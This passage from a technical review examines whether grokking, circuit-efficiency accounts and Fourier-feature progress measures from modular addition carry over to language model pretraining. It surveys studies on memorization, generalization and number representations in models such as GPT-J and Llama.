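Nanda and colleagues require a progress measure to be smooth, early and causally linked to the ability. These conditions are a good start, but researchers can be misled in more ways when studying pretraining than when studying modular addition, so a study that claims transfer should pass six tests.

1. **The researchers fix the measure before they know the outcome.** Anyone who tries enough measures on a finished run will find one that happened to move at the right time. Schaeffer and colleagues give the same warning about abilities. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores each and results for about 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (their paper says about a million), and some of them will show a jump by chance.

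2. **The measure moves before the ability does.** If the two move together, the measure may only be another way of observing the ability. Researchers have to use a continuous score for the ability here, since almost anything smooth will appear to lead an all-or-nothing score.

3. **Changing the measured structure changes the ability.** Without this test, a common cause could be moving both. Barez and colleagues describe a suitable design, the forked run, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint, alter a single factor and compare the resulting models. If suppressing a circuit while it forms delays the ability, and equally large changes elsewhere in the network do not, the circuit probably matters to how the ability develops.

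4. **The measure beats simple predictors.** Nearly everything in a language model changes as it sees more tokens, so any two quantities are likely to be correlated over a training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also usually changes on a schedule. Lowering it can make the loss drop and shift the model's internals at the same time, and a rerun with a different schedule would expose this. The overall loss is a serious rival in its own right, as explained below.

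5. **The result repeats across seeds and models.** A single run may have peculiarities that no other run shares. Barez and colleagues report that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in language models trained from different seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

6. **The checkpoints are close enough to order the events.** Suppose researchers save the model every 1,000 steps, and both the measure and the ability change between steps 5,000 and 6,000. Nobody can then say which came first. If they also run an expensive benchmark at only every fifth checkpoint, the ability will seem to arrive late, and the measure will seem to have given a warning.

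The case for the overall loss comes from the same 2024 paper that criticized the Brier score. According to that paper, the sharp improvement occurs when a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and the score alone is not responsible for it. The paper therefore redefines an emergent ability as one that models with lower pretraining loss have and models with higher loss lack (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Developers already record that loss, so an internal measure that takes months of reverse-engineering is useful as a warning only if it predicts when the ability will appear better than the loss curve does. Even if it doesn't, it could still help explain how the ability arises.

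The tests can also distinguish evidence against a scoring artefact from evidence of a progress measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures of linguistic structure during training, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they jumped together. This is decent evidence that the jumps are not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. It is not evidence of a progress measure, because none of the measures needs to have moved before the others, and a single outside cause, such as a change in the training settings, could also make them all jump at once.

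The original modular addition study doesn't pass every test either. Its main measures relied on key frequencies taken from the finished network, and the researchers did not try to show that the measures predicted the timing of grokking in each run better than a simpler quantity could.

### Explaining a transition and forecasting one

Researchers can explain a transition using data from the whole training run, including its end, but to forecast one they must specify in advance a signal, its threshold, the ability that should follow, and how soon it should appear. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later changes in behaviour is retrospective. They argue that early-warning signals need testing on outcomes that are still unknown before anyone relies on them.

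A study that examines only runs in which an ability appeared also cannot measure how often the signal gives a false alarm, rising when no ability follows. On modular addition, networks that saw 10% or 20% of the table had not grokked after 40,000 epochs. A useful warning system would have to distinguish early on between these networks and those that were about to generalize. Excluded loss gave no false alarm in the run without weight decay, which is mildly encouraging, but one run is too few to estimate an error rate.

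Researchers can forecast whether an ability will emerge without knowing anything about the circuits behind it. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Snell and colleagues (2024), who used the fact that fine-tuning, or further training on the target task, makes an ability appear in weaker models. In small models, they measured how much this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used the result to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

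To be useful for safety, a forecast has to be good enough to act on. Barez and colleagues outline a procedure in which developers choose an acceptable range for a quantity in advance, monitor the quantity at each checkpoint, intervene if it leaves that range, and check that the intervention worked. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

### The evidence on large-scale pretraining

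Barez and colleagues conclude that current studies have not shown that the quantitative findings from grokking transfer directly to large-scale pretraining. They base this on the many differences between the two settings, including dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

Further runs by Nanda and colleagues suggest that these differences are serious, because much smaller ones changed the outcome on the same task. When they raised the modulus from 113 to 401 and still trained on 30% of the pairs, the training set grew from about 3,800 sums to about 48,000. The network then generalized immediately, and none of the six weight decay settings they tried produced grokking. With a modulus of 53, which gave about 840 training sums, the network never generalized at the original weight decay of 1 but grokked at 5. If the phases can vanish when the modulus increases, there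 is no reason to expect their timing in a small network to hold for a language model.

This conclusion covers only quantitative findings, though, such as how long each phase lasts or how far ahead a measure moves. It is also only that nobody has shown these findings to transfer, not that someone tried and failed. The procedure could still transfer. Barez and colleagues point to language models in which an internal structure formed before the ability it supports. On the three phases, they say that grokking occurs almost exclusively in closed domains, but that general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour. How much the differences between the settings matter depends on which of them grokking requires.

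## Whether the conditions for grokking exist in pretraining

### New data and repeated data

Nanda and colleagues ran the most direct test of what grokking requires. On three tasks, they compared networks that got new random examples at every step with networks that saw the same few hundred examples repeatedly. On the repeated-sequence task, networks grokked only when trained on the limited set.

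The other tasks were five-digit addition and a simpler task called skip trigrams. In skip trigrams, the input is a string of numbers from 0 to 19, exactly one of which is 10 or more, and the network has to output that number. It can do this by learning ten separate associations.

| Task | New examples at every step | Small fixed training set |
|---|---|---|
| Five-digit addition | Sudden drops, no gap between training and test loss | Grokking with 700 examples |
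| Repeated sequences | Sudden drop, no gap | Grokking with 512 examples |
| Skip trigrams | Sudden drop, no gap | Grokking with 512 examples |

There are about ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so an addition network trained on new examples almost never received the same pair twice. Its phase changes therefore cannot depend on a memorized solution that later disappears.

Nanda and colleagues speculate that phase changes come from circuits whose parts are little use on their own, as with induction heads. At first, every part works poorly, and improving any one barely helps. As each part gets better, improving the others helps more, and learning speeds up. If this is right, phase changes should be common in pretraining whether or not grokking happens there.

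Repeating a small dataset doesn't always produce grokking, though. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the addition table for modulus 401. Networks trained on 30% or 20% of the table (20% is about 32,000 sums) generalized immediately, while those trained on 10% or 5% memorized their sums and never generalized. If some share between 10% and 20% leads to grokking, the range is narrow.

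The type of regularization matters too. Dropout at rates of 0.2 and 0.5 led to grokking on modular addition in all three runs at each rate. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, did not lead to grokking at any of three strengths. Nanda and colleagues suggest that Fourier multiplication needs many neurons working together, which this penalty discourages. They also report that weaker weight decay delays grokking, but their epoch counts show the opposite, so the counts are probably in the wrong order.

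### Why a network would give up a memorized solution

These experiments show when grokking happens but do not explain why a network with perfect training accuracy would change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation based on the cost of weights. With weight decay, training in effect minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2,$$

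where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss on the training examples, $P$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay. Larger logits lower the first term even when every training answer is already right, but they need larger weights, which raise the second term.

Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay favours the general solution because it needs smaller weights. Varma and colleagues made this testable by defining a circuit as more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. If the general circuit is more efficient, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

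The general circuit must also be learned more slowly than the memorizing one, or there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, whose strengths were learned by gradient descent. When the general table was more efficient but slower to grow, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was less efficient than the memorized table, test loss never fell. When both grew equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss. They present the simulation as evidence that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, and don't claim that it predicts the timing in a real network.

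A memorizing circuit has to store each new training example, so the weights it needs grow with the training set. A general solution already gives the right answer on new examples, so the weights it needs stay the same. At some training set size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size, the two solutions need equally large weights. The network should keep memorizing below that size, where memorization needs smaller weights, and should eventually generalize above it.

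To measure separately how large the weights must be for memorizing and for generalizing, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on so many correct sums that the Fourier solution produced over 95% of the size of the logits. As the training set grew, memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while generalizing networks did not. The results varied a lot between seeds, which the researchers think may be due to differences in the key frequencies.

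### Losing a general solution, or learning half of one

The best evidence for this account is that Varma and colleagues used it to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has already generalized should return to memorization if it continues training on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size, because memorization becomes the more efficient solution again. As predicted, networks that had learned modular addition from the full table fell from perfect test accuracy to almost zero when the remaining subset was small enough, although they had seen every answer before.

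Varma and colleagues found that this happened at nearly the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried. This also fits the account, because the strength of weight decay affects how fast a network changes but not which circuit is more efficient. They also found ungrokking on several other arithmetic and symmetric-group tasks, again mostly at sizes that did not depend on weight decay.

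The other prediction was semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network may end up with a mixture of both, reaching only middling test accuracy. Semi-grokking was harder to find. Among 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums, at least six clearly ended in this state, and many others stayed in it for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network with 1,532 sums reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%.

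Given these runs, some networks that failed to grok may only have needed more time. Nanda and colleagues gave nearly the same network 20% of the table, or about 2,550 sums, and it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues used less data than that in all 200 of these runs. The same explanation could apply to the modulus-53 network that grokked only when Nanda and colleagues raised its weight decay from 1 to 5. They suggest that the network needed stronger decay to favour the general solution, but on the efficiency account stronger decay would only have made it generalize sooner.

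The critical dataset size also depends on the network's earlier training. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 sums, while ungrokking networks still had that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues admit that a single critical size is an oversimplification. They consider the account's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since grokking can occur without weight decay, and speculate that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker effect.

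For language models, the more important assumption is that circuits fall into two groups, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. A sudden switch requires this gap. Varma and colleagues expect language modelling to involve many families of circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. Efficiency is also harder to define for language models, because their circuits never fit the training data perfectly. A model with many intermediate solutions could move gradually from recall to general rules, without a long plateau.

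### Models too small to memorize their data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the efficiency account to models of different sizes by training one-layer transformers of varying width on addition modulo 113. A network of width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 sums, while one of width 32 needed 4,000, so the critical dataset size was smaller for larger models. When Huang and colleagues assigned random answers to all 12,769 pairs, larger models also memorized more of them.

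Grokking therefore needs a training set that is large enough to make the general solution cheaper but small enough for the model to memorize completely. Outside that range, other things happen:

| Training set | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Small enough to memorize, below the critical size | The network memorizes and never generalizes |
| Close to the critical size | Semi-grokking |
| Small enough to memorize, above the critical size | Grokking |
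| Too large to memorize | "Progression": the network memorizes part of the data, then training and test accuracy rise together |

Progression is the most relevant outcome for pretraining if, as seems likely, a large corpus contains far more than a model can memorize. Huang and colleagues observed it in a network of width 8 with 3,000 training sums. This network could not get its training loss close to zero by memorizing, so learning the rule also improved its answers to the training sums, and weight decay wasn't needed to favor the general solution. The overall size of the weights increased as the network generalized, whereas in grokking it fell. Not every seed showed progression, and those that did generalized at different speeds.

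Huang and colleagues also tried to imitate the mixture of tasks in pretraining. They combined 3,000 modular sums with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers, so models could only memorize them. A different operation symbol distinguished these problems from the sums. With this mixture, models had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalize on addition than when they learned addition alone. Doubling the number of random problems hardly changed this.

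Their explanation is that a model has to keep memorizing the random problems, so it can't switch methods on the sums until it has plenty of spare capacity. They compare this to a language model that has to store facts about the world while developing general abilities such as reasoning. The analogy is imperfect because facts in text usually have some structure, unlike random answers. They report the best of three runs for each setting and acknowledge that they studied only algorithmic tasks.

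### A race between memorizing and generalizing

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye found that models with considerably more capacity than they needed to memorize the training set still generalized immediately instead of grokking. Their explanation is that grokking requires both enough capacity to memorize and memorizing to be faster than generalizing.

They measured both speeds with two-layer transformers. Generalization time was the number of epochs until validation accuracy reached 99% on modular division, with half of the table used for training. Memorization time was the number of epochs until training accuracy reached 99% on random data containing the same amount of information. They repeated this for ten prime moduli between 97 and 139, a range of model widths and ten seeds for each combination.

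The smallest models learned neither the training set nor the rule within 5,000 epochs. Somewhat larger ones generalized before they could memorize, so there was no delay. Memorization time and generalization time both fell as models grew, but memorization time fell faster, and beyond a certain size models memorized first and generalized later. Across the ten moduli, the size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which every seed began to show a delay (rank correlation 0.988). However, the crossing size was typically about 48% larger.

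Memorization time depended mainly on how full the model was. Song and Ye estimated that their models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, and fitted the formula

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f},$$

where $f$ is the information in the random data divided by the model's estimated capacity. When the data take up a tenth of the capacity, this gives about 37 epochs. When they take up half, it gives about 3,100. The formula describes networks with $f$ between about 0.02 and 0.51, so it says nothing reliable about a model whose training data exceed its capacity, except that the trend is toward slower and slower memorization.

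Song and Ye also used the formulas for the two times to predict the effect of larger datasets. A larger modulus means more training examples, and they calculated that no model of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168 (95% range 149 to 193). When they tested larger moduli, the range of model sizes that grokked consistently did shrink. They still found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. This fits the earlier result from Nanda and colleagues, who could not produce grokking with a modulus of 401 at any share of the data they tried.

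"Consistent grokking" here means that all ten seeds had some delay, even a single epoch. At a modulus of 199, 30 of the 190 runs still had a delay. When Song and Ye repeated 24 combinations of modulus and model width, the shortest delay in each was between 0 and 16 epochs. Their results therefore concern delayed generalization more than the very long gaps in the first grokking experiments.

We also cannot get an answer by putting a language model's size into these formulas. The relationship held when Song and Ye varied weight decay, learning rate, the share of training data and the arithmetic operation, but the prediction error changed each time. Tests with deeper networks and different starting weights were inconclusive. The direction of the effects seems more likely to carry over. Larger models memorize faster, which favours delayed generalization, while larger datasets slow memorization,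 which works against it. Pretraining usually increases both model size and dataset size.

### From sums to facts

Modular addition follows a single rule, which stays the same size as the table of sums grows. Besides rules like this, language models learn huge numbers of facts, and many of their abilities involve combining those facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies grokking on an artificial task that requires learning facts and combining them.

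Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, 40,000 in all. Each fact links one entity to another by a relation such as "employer" or "birthplace". If Ana's employer is Ben and Ben's birthplace is Lima, then the birthplace of Ana's employer is Lima. They call the individual facts atomic and the conclusions from two of them inferred. They trained the network on all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, and tested whether it could answer questions about new inferred facts directly, without writing out the middle step.

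The network was an eight-layer transformer like GPT-2. In the main experiment, the training set held 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact available for combination. After about 14,000 steps, the network got more than 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on new inferred questions had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. At 512 examples per step, that is roughly 23 passes through the dataset to fit it and over 1,000 to generalize.

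The ratio of inferred to atomic facts largely determined how long the network took to generalize to new questions. With 18 inferred facts for each atomic one, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was no real grokking. This required an unusually complete training set. The dataset allowed only about 19 inferences for each atomic fact, so the network had seen nearly all of them.

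Adding more entities while keeping the ratio fixed, however, left the gap between the training and test curves about the same, measured in epochs. Wang and colleagues conclude that grokking depends on the distribution of the data rather than its size.

This appears to contradict the critical dataset size, but the two results fit together once one counts what each solution has to store. With $N$ atomic facts and a ratio of $\phi$, memorization needs about

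$$N + \phi N$$

stored facts, one for every training example. The general solution needs at most $2N$, because it looks up one atomic fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, and the two sets of layers need separate copies. At a ratio of 7.2, that is $8.2N$ against $2N$. Adding entities increases $N$ in both expressions and leaves the comparison unchanged. In modular addition the rule stays the same size however many sums there are, so adding sums makes only memorization more expensive.

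Wang and colleagues then followed the circuit across checkpoints. They replaced one internal state of the network with the state produced by a slightly different question, and recorded how often the answer changed. When training accuracy levelled off, the middle entity (Ben, in the example) could already be read from the fifth layer, but replacing that state had little effect on the answer. The effect grew during the long delay, as the upper layers learned to use the middle entity to look up the second fact. This is a good example, in a task other than arithmetic, of a circuit forming while training accuracy is already perfect, although the analysis used only training questions.

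More training did not help with every fact. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the atomic facts, which appeared in training alone but never as part of an inference. After 2 million steps, the network still could not combine them. Its upper layers had stored copies only of facts that had been the second step of some training example, so the set-aside facts were missing where the network needed them. Wang and colleagues suggested that sharing memory between layers might solve this.

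*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) uses a transformer that reuses the same weights in successive layers. Given enough atomic and combined facts, it formed a stable general circuit and transferred as well as a grokked model, without the long period of extra training. On questions similar to those in training, a model that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as one that had. A grokked model also did not necessarily reason through a general circuit.

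Like Fourier features, a two-step reasoning circuit in a fully trained language model is therefore not proof of grokking, because the model may have seen enough varied examples to learn the circuit directly.

### What to expect in pretraining

None of these studies trained a model on ordinary text, so any prediction about pretraining is an inference from them. The safest prediction is that a language model will not grok its corpus as a whole, because most of the text appears about once and the model never comes close to fitting all of it, and probably couldn't memorize it. Phase changes in individual abilities are much more likely, and so is something like progression, in which learning a rule simultaneously improves the loss on text the model has seen and text it hasn't.

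Grokking could still happen in small parts of the corpus. Suppose many websites copy the same few hundred solved exercises, and hardly any other text contains exercises of that type. The model might learn to repeat the copied answers early and to solve new exercises only much later. The exercises would have to follow a common rule that the model could not easily learn elsewhere, and keep appearing after the model had memorized them. Muckatira and colleagues, among others, have looked for delays in particular abilities during pretraining.

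Rare data would be unlikely to produce grokking without repetition. If the model sees each of a few examples only once, it may do badly on both those examples and new ones, leaving no gap in performance for later training to close. Repeated data with no common rule, such as a list of phone numbers, would lead only to memorization.

Even where the conditions are right, pretraining may end before grokking occurs. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues' network needed over 1,000 passes through its training data to generalize, and ordinary text probably states a much smaller share of the possible inferences than that data did. Weight decay also acts slowly. At their settings (learning rate 0.0001, weight decay 0.1), a weight that did nothing useful would take about 69,000 steps to halve, nearly five times as long as the network took to fit its training data. I can't rule out faster routes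 in larger models, but many local cases might stop at memorization.

Larger models, which memorize faster, might also get there faster, but nobody has measured this on text.

To recognize a local case of grokking, researchers would need to test the model on new examples that follow the same rule as the repeated ones. If accuracy on both sets rose together, a phase change or progression would be a better explanation than grokking.

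## Number representations in pretrained language models

Arithmetic is the natural place to check whether the Fourier metrics themselves carry over to language models. The last digit of written numbers repeats every ten numbers, and even and odd numbers alternate, so a model could use these periodic patterns to add. Several studies have found periodic representations of numbers, called Fourier features, in trained models. Far fewer have examined whether these features track progress during training.

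### Waves in trained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add two numbers up to 260. The model correctly answered 99.7% of unseen questions, which were short prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93". They then converted each layer's output into scores for all the possible answers and applied a Fourier transform to them. Only a few of the high-frequency components were large, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

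Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so the model needs the size of the answer as well as its remainders. Slow waves, with periods of up to 520, raise the scores of all numbers of roughly the right size, which for 15 + 93 means numbers near 108. The wave with period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, and the wave with period 10 raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. If the slow waves narrow the answer down to within four either way, the last digit is enough to identify it.

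To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones (periods of about ten or less). They did so in the attention layers, in the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that process each position separately), or in both:

| Filtered layers | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

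The model's errors also fit this explanation. Without the slow waves in the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

The fast waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on sums alone, it reached 94.4% accuracy, had no large fast waves and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54%, but with fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model it reached 100% on all five seeds. This shows that pretrained embeddings help, but the gain may not come from the waves, because embeddings contain other information too. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) links some arithmetic errors to embeddings that fit the wave pattern imprecisely, and reports that moving those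 embeddings closer to the pattern improved accuracy. It also reports an exception, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings deviate from the pattern.

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, had similar waves without any fine-tuning when Zhou and colleagues first showed it four worked examples. They could not see the internals of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they inspected those models' errors instead. Every wrong answer was off by a multiple of ten, which they take as a hint of the same mechanism. This is weak evidence, because a model that adds digit by digit and drops a carry would make the same errors.

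Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had been fine-tuned on addition. They describe the models' representation of a number as a helix, which combines a straight line that grows with the number and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The helix needs nine values per number.

They tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it one sum, replacing its internal state for the first number with the state from another sum, and measuring how much the score of the other sum's answer rose. The actual state from the other sum raised the score by up to 8.34. Reconstructing that state from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a reconstruction from the nine directions in which the states vary most and 3.09 for one from a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers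 in shuffled order had no such effect.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then adds much as the modular addition network does. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two helices, so it remains a hypothesis that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities. The helix captured less than the nine directions did on three of their six tasks, including integer division, so it is probably not the whole representation of a number.

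Decimal notation makes 2, 5 and 10 special, and different language models end up with these same periods, so researchers could choose which periods to measure with the Fourier metrics before training starts. They could not do this for modular addition, where the key frequencies were different in every run because 113 is prime and no frequency has an advantage over any other.

### One algorithm or many rules

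In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They concluded instead that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely. For instance, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to results with a particular remainder.

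About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for Llama3-8B to do arithmetic nearly as well as with all of them. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Enough rules applied to the problems the model got wrong, but they gave the right answer less total support than on problems it got right.

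The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even results follows a rule, but its activity is also a wave with period 2. Similarly, a rule about a range of results resembles part of a wave with a long period. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a role but consider them only part of the explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves and kept roughly 75% of the performance, so rules that aren't periodic may also contribute.

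The disagreement matters for progress measures because a single algorithm may work badly until all its parts are in place, whereas a collection of independent rules can improve one rule at a time. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this rule-by-rule improvement in 13 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to the final step 143,000. The neurons that followed a given rule at the end took on that rule gradually. On average, these neurons accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution at each checkpoint. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an older mechanism.

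This is evidence against a long transition from memorized answers to rules, but only for the part of training examined. The analysis started at step 23,000 because that was the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. The model developed that performance in the first 16% of training, which could have included a short period of memorization.

### Spikes without usable structure

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) questioned in *Convergent Evolution* whether strong waves show that a model has learned anything about remainders. They trained several kinds of model, most with around 300 million parameters, for one pass over the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each number from 0 to 999 had its own token and therefore its own embedding, a list of 1,024 values.

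They measured these embeddings in two ways. A Fourier transform gave the power at each period, and they call a clear peak at one period a spike. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the embedding what remainder a number leaves when divided by $T$. With 1,024 values for each of only 1,000 numbers, such a classifier could fit almost any labels, so they scored it on numbers left out of its training. The score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

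$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

They give it as a percentage, so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system examined, including large transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same spikes appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

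Probes for the remainder after division by 10, which is simply the last digit, reached a kappa of 85 on the transformer, or about 87% of numbers right, and 78 on Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network. They stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though it had more power at period 10 than the transformer. The LSTM's different optimizer doesn't explain the gap, because the transformer still scored 72 when Fu and colleagues trained it with that optimizer.

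### How a spike can be useless

A small example based on their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding is a single value, and the task is to separate even numbers from odd ones with one cutoff. Here are two possible embeddings of the numbers 0 to 9:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
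| Interleaved | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 14 |

In the clustered embedding, all the even numbers lie below 0.5 and all the odd ones at 2 or above, so a cutoff at 1 separates them. In the interleaved embedding, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so no cutoff classifies more than six of the ten correctly, and the best accuracy approaches 50% as the list gets longer.

Yet the power at period 2 is the same in both, and both have a peak there. The power depends only on how far apart the group averages are. If $\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and its overtones, and $N$ is how many numbers there are, then

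$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \text{variance of the group averages}.$$

The group averages are 0.2 and 2.2 in the clustered embedding and 6 and 8 in the interleaved one. They differ by 2 in both, so the variance between the groups is 1 and the power at period 2 is 10 in each embedding. The variance within each group is 0.02 for the clustered values and 18 for the interleaved ones, but the power at period 2 doesn't reflect this difference.

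Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. For any period and any power, however large, there are embeddings from which no linear classifier can do noticeably better than guessing. The theorem's other claim, that no linear probe can beat chance when there is no power at period $T$, is slightly too strong. If three even numbers have the values 0, 0 and 3 and three odd numbers all have the value 1, the averages are equal and the power at period 2 is zero, but a cutoff at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. The claim does hold for the type of probe that Fu and colleagues trained, logistic regression on groups of equal size.

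Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the direction of the variation also matters. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit vary so much along some directions that the differences between digits are obscured. Along the direction that best separates the digits, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. When Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kappa rose to 85 for evenness and 39 for the last digit.

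### What the model learns remainders from

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer fixed and changed what it could learn from the text. In some runs they restricted which tokens could influence each other, and in others they replaced the numbers.

| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53 |
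| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context of two tokens | 41 |
| Number sequences taken from other documents | 29 |
| Each number drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies | Chance |

The spikes survived all of these changes. In the last row, numbers had no relation to the surrounding words or to each other, so the model could learn only how common each number was, which was enough to produce the spikes. To learn remainders, the model needed data on which words and other numbers appear with each number.

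Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned both kinds of model on addition with six and nine digits. The model pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on random numbers, although both had similar spikes before fine-tuning. Kappa therefore matched later learning better than the spikes did. But the comparison doesn't show that separable remainders caused the advantage, because randomizing the numbers also destroyed everything else the model could have learned about them.

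In larger, fully trained models, spikes and usable structure occur together. Fu and colleagues probed eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. In all of them, kappa was at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Scores were lower for remainders unrelated to decimal notation. For division by 7, most of the models were near chance, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.

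### What happens during training

Fu and colleagues tracked both measurements through the pretraining of a transformer. The power and the probe accuracy for periods 2, 5 and 10 rose smoothly from the start, with no plateau or jump. They contrast this with modular addition, where they say structured representations "appear abruptly after prolonged memorization".

That misdescribes the earlier result. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, the circuit formed gradually while test loss stayed flat, and the weights concentrated sharply on a few frequencies only later, during the cleanup phase.

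So a smooth rise in Fourier structure doesn't by itself distinguish pretraining from grokking. Fu and colleagues would have needed to track the model's ability to add during training to find out whether the structure in pretraining also grew while test performance stayed flat. They don't report this, and they note that models of this size, trained on so little text, are too weak for most mathematical tests. Both of their curves also summarize a thousand numbers, so they could hide sudden changes in how the model represents individual numbers.

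They also trained transformers of the same size only on addition, with two seeds for each of two optimizers. On numbers of up to nine digits, training and test accuracy rose smoothly to nearly perfect with both optimizers, without grokking. Large numbers took up several tokens of three digits each, so the model had to produce the answer in pieces, each a sum modulo 1,000, sometimes with a carry. The embeddings developed the usual spikes, and kappa was nearly perfect for division by 2, 5 and 10.

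The results were different for adding numbers of up to three digits. Only about 500,000 such sums have an answer that fits into one token, so the models went through the data roughly 1,000 times. With the AdamW optimizer, one seed grokked, and its test accuracy jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. The other seed never generalized, but its training accuracy never reached 100% either, so it isn't an example of a network that memorized and then failed to grok.

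Kappa stayed near chance in all the three-digit runs, including the one that grokked, so a model can evidently learn to add without representing the last digit in a way that a linear probe can find in its embeddings. Predicting a sum as a single token doesn't require the model to treat numbers as remainders, and Fu and colleagues report that the periods in these networks varied with the optimizer and the seed. Separable decimal structure appeared without grokking in pretraining and in nine-digit addition, while one three-digit run grokked without that structure. Two seeds per setting are enough to show that these cases occur, but too few to estimate how often.

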